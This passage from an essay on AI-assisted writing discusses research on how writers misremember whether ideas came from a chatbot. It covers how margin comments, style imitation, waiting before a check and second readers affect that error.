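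The advice rests on the finding that participants remembered the source of the AI's ideas much better when the AI had also written the sentence. But every participant switched between all four workflows, so the experiment does not show what happens when a writer uses only one.

Participants seem to have relied heavily on the wording to infer an idea's source, so better memory for ideas may not be the main reason for the difference. A consistent workflow makes wording a reliable clue to the source, even if the writer's memory for ideas is no better.

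Using AI for both steps also has drawbacks. Participants recognised 87.9 per cent of the solutions they had produced this way, compared with 97.3 per cent when they wrote up the AI's ideas themselves. An author who follows the advice by letting the chatbot write everything may know where her paper came from but remember less of what is in it. She may also have thought less about whether its ideas work.

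Margin comments are another way to keep an AI's contributions separate from the text. In *AnchoredAI*, Lou, Crowley and colleagues (2025) had 22 university students revise sample essays in Microsoft Word, with AI feedback either in a chat panel or in comments attached to particular passages. When correcting grammar and style, students pasted an average of 35 words at a time with comments and 199 with chat. With comments, they felt more in control of the revision and more like its main contributor, but found the work much more demanding.

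Lou and colleagues did not use the students' own essays or test what the students remembered. One student said of the comments that "it suggests what to do—it doesn't tell you what to write". Such comments probably encourage closer reading, but the student is still putting the AI's idea into words. A writer might later remember making the change but forget that the AI proposed it, unless the comment stays attached to the passage.

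### When AI text sounds like the writer

Some tools deliberately make AI text feel more like the writer's own. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) had 176 people write an email alone, a project proposal with AI suggestions and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI "coach" called Emma. Half supplied a sample of their earlier writing, and the AI imitated its style.

Participants felt less ownership of the AI-assisted texts than of the email, by about 1.0 and 0.85 points on a seven-point scale. Imitating their style restored about 0.43 points, but also raised the share of AI text in their drafts by about 5 percentage points, from roughly 30 per cent.

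An AI that imitates the writer's style may make source memory worse. Most participants in the AI Memory Gap experiment mentioned writing style as a clue to who had written a sentence, and imitation makes that clue less useful. Research with human partners also suggests that people confuse sources more when the sources are alike. Writers accept more text from an AI that imitates them, so they have more to misremember. The editor showed suggestions in grey but turned them black once the writer accepted them, so they looked the same as the writer's own text.

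The effect could be small or even reversed. Style doesn't help a writer trace an idea she has put into her own words, so the analyst could not have relied on it anyway. A suggestion that already sounds right may also need less reworking, and reworking is one of the main causes of false claims. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much people edited, and they did not measure source memory. They could test it by inviting participants back after a week, because their software logged every accepted suggestion.

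The researchers also propose a "rephrase in my voice" button for writers who like an AI's idea but not its phrasing. The button would put the AI's idea in a sentence that looks like the writer's own, and if she later mistook the sentence for hers, she would probably claim the idea too. But they also suggest lasting marks on AI text and a running total of the AI's share. A tool could combine these with style imitation, so that a writer keeps her voice and can still tell what came from the AI.

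### Changing the label or waiting

Experiments with false labels found that people judged their own arguments and decisions more critically when they seemed to be someone else's. An author cannot easily get this effect by herself, because she knows who wrote the paper. Even with short arguments they had written minutes earlier, about half of the participants said they had noticed the false label. Removing names from an office's drafts would hardly stop the analyst from recognising two pages about a street she knows.

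The author could instead check every idea as if a stranger had sent it. She would not need to remember where each idea came from, but pretending that an idea is a stranger's may work less well than believing it, and the label experiments tested only people who believed the labels. Treating every idea as a chatbot's would be riskier, because an author who trusts chatbots might then check less.

Waiting before the check may help, because proofreading research suggests that people overlook errors in a text they know extremely well. But it also gives the author time to forget which ideas were the AI's. Suppose she mistakes 5 per cent of the AI's ideas for her own on the day she writes and 62 per cent a week later, and misses ten more errors per hundred in ideas she thinks are hers. Waiting would then add about six missed errors per hundred (0.57 × 10), and would be worthwhile only if the break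 helped her catch more than that.

The 62 per cent comes from the AI Memory Gap experiment, but the other values are invented. If the author keeps the chat log and rereads it before the check, she can benefit from the break without relying on a week-old memory.

### A reader who did not prompt the AI

A second reader who never worked on the chatbot's idea cannot mistake it for her own. She has not spent a month supporting the tax, and the chat has not changed her views on penalties. She may also know things that the author overlooked. These are good reasons to expect her to catch more than the author would, although they come from research on memory and judgment rather than from a trial with AI-assisted documents.

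The author's mistake about the source can still affect the second reader. If the analyst sincerely presents the tax as her own work, a colleague who respects her may trust it as much as she trusts the analyst, and ask fewer questions than she would about a chatbot's proposal. A log or a note in the draft would correct this, but only if it covers ideas. A document history that marks only pasted sentences could lead the colleague to concentrate on those and assume that the analyst had thought through the rest.

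Much of the benefit could disappear if the second reader uses the same AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that the author misses 80 of every 100 errors. A second reader who misses 60 per cent of those would leave 48. If she relies on the chatbot that helped write the paper, and it has the same gaps, she might miss 90 per cent and leave 72. Two approvals may then provide little more protection than one.

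In the analyst's case, the chatbot had no information about the city's register, and it would still have none if a colleague asked it to review the tax. It may also have given her the same preference for penalties. Another model would help only if it had different information or biases. Someone who maintains the register could spot the problem from the proposal alone.
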